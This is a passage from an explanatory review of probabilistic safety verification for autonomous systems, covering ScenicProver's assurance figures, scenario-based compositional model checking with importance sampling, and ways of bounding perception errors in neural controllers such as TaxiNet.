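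In 8 hours, the single-block test completed 1,752 runs without a failure, so the drone is safe with at least 99.61% probability at 99.9% confidence. The combined analysis simulated 1,738 runs, also without a failure, and the proof covered another 1,980 cases, which raises the probability to at least 99.81% at the same confidence. The upper bound on the failure rate falls by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%, because the proof more than doubles the number of cases counted toward it. The 8 hours don't include the time people spent writing proofs, some of which Vin and colleagues call highly non-trivial in the braking study.

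### Distribution, simulator and outside assumptions

All these figures apply to the distribution defined by the Scenic program. If the braking car drove only in the conditions without sensor guarantees, its lower bound would fall from 94.59% to 92.34%, because the lower bound for perception in those conditions is 93.34%. ScenicProver does not test whether the program's distribution matches real traffic, but it records in the assurance case which scenario file the tests used, so a regulator can examine the program.

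Vin and colleagues note that the figures also apply only to the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The gap is especially wide in the braking study, where the sensors are short pieces of code that add errors to the true distance. The "camera" adds a little random noise and contains no neural network. ScenicProver can use realistic sensors from a simulator, but this study does not show how well the method works with them.

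Vin and colleagues defend the outside assumptions by arguing that manufacturers' specifications are themselves regulated and that engineers could measure braking separately. This is reasonable, since certification already relies on such evidence. But an assumption also limits the result. If the figure assumed for the brakes is 99%, even perfect perception could not raise the figure for the car above 99%. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that when engineers combine probabilistic guarantees, they must keep the assumptions about inputs and model accuracy attached to the result.

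### Splitting the drive instead of the car

Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, divide the scenario rather than the system. They used the MetaDrive simulator to test a neural network that drives a car on four kinds of road: a straight section, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. From these runs they estimated how the car would perform on longer routes, such as a straight section followed by an intersection, without simulating those routes.

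A car that arrives from a straight road may enter the intersection faster than the cars in the separate intersection tests did. The method therefore gives each intersection run the weight

(how likely a car from the straight road is to arrive in this state) / (how likely the tests were to start in it).

If arriving cars are twice as likely to enter at 10 m/s as the test cars were, runs that start at 10 m/s count double. This technique, importance sampling, corrects for the difference between the two distributions, but it fails if the tests never start in states that arriving cars reach. The method also tracks how close each run is to breaking a rule. If a rule allows only one near-stop, for example, the method must record whether the car has already made one.

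The researchers compared the estimates with direct simulation on seven routes and four rules, using 1,000 runs for each route and for each kind of road. Most estimates were within a few percentage points. The largest error was 11.6 points, on a route with the curve, intersection and roundabout in random order, where direct simulation gave 31.0% and the method gave 42.6%. The estimates have no guaranteed bound, so they cannot replace a contract's probability in ScenicProver.

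With 15 minutes per test, the method produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as direct simulation, partly because it simulated the different kinds of road in parallel. Its results differed from the 1,000-run results by an average of 2.9 points, compared with 3.9 for direct simulation. When both had the same total computing time, the average differences were 3.8 points for the method and 3.9 for direct simulation, so the method was about as accurate for a single route. It saves computing time by reusing the same short runs for many routes.

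### Neural perception in changing conditions

Other recent work includes real perception errors in the calculation. Watson and colleagues, who built separate error tables for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions, also calculated the effect of a change in lighting. The worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline was 32% for 20 steps in bright light followed by 20 in the dark, and 37% in the opposite order.

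They also have a rule for an unknown order of conditions. Suppose that from any starting distribution in some set, each stretch of the journey has an error probability of at most ε, and the aircraft, if it makes no error, ends the stretch with a distribution in the same set. Then the error probability over k stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k,

whatever order they come in. With ε = 1% and 20 stretches, the limit is about 18%. The calculation treats the measured error rates as exact, although they come from a finite set of images.

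Perception contracts remove the need to model images. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), such a contract describes a range of outputs that includes those of the real network in at least some conditions and is narrow enough to prove the whole system safe. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly treats the network's output as the true value plus an error. It uses data to set bounds on the error that depend on the system's state, then calculates which states the system can reach. *CUBICS* (2026) gives a component a separate contract for each situation but leaves combining contracts across several components to future work.

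In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address the possibility that conditions change after the analysis. They first use data to calculate a range, rather than a single value, for each error probability, and find the lowest probability of safe behaviour that these ranges allow. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely its error probabilities are to fall within the same ranges. The result might be a 90% chance that the old analysis still applies, in which case the system is safe with at least 95% probability.

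The method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones in tests on a synthetic navigation task and a mountain car that estimates its position from images. ScenicProver's users could use it to check a perception contract against new conditions. However, it needs data on both the true and estimated states under those conditions, and it assumes that the controller and the system's motion are known.
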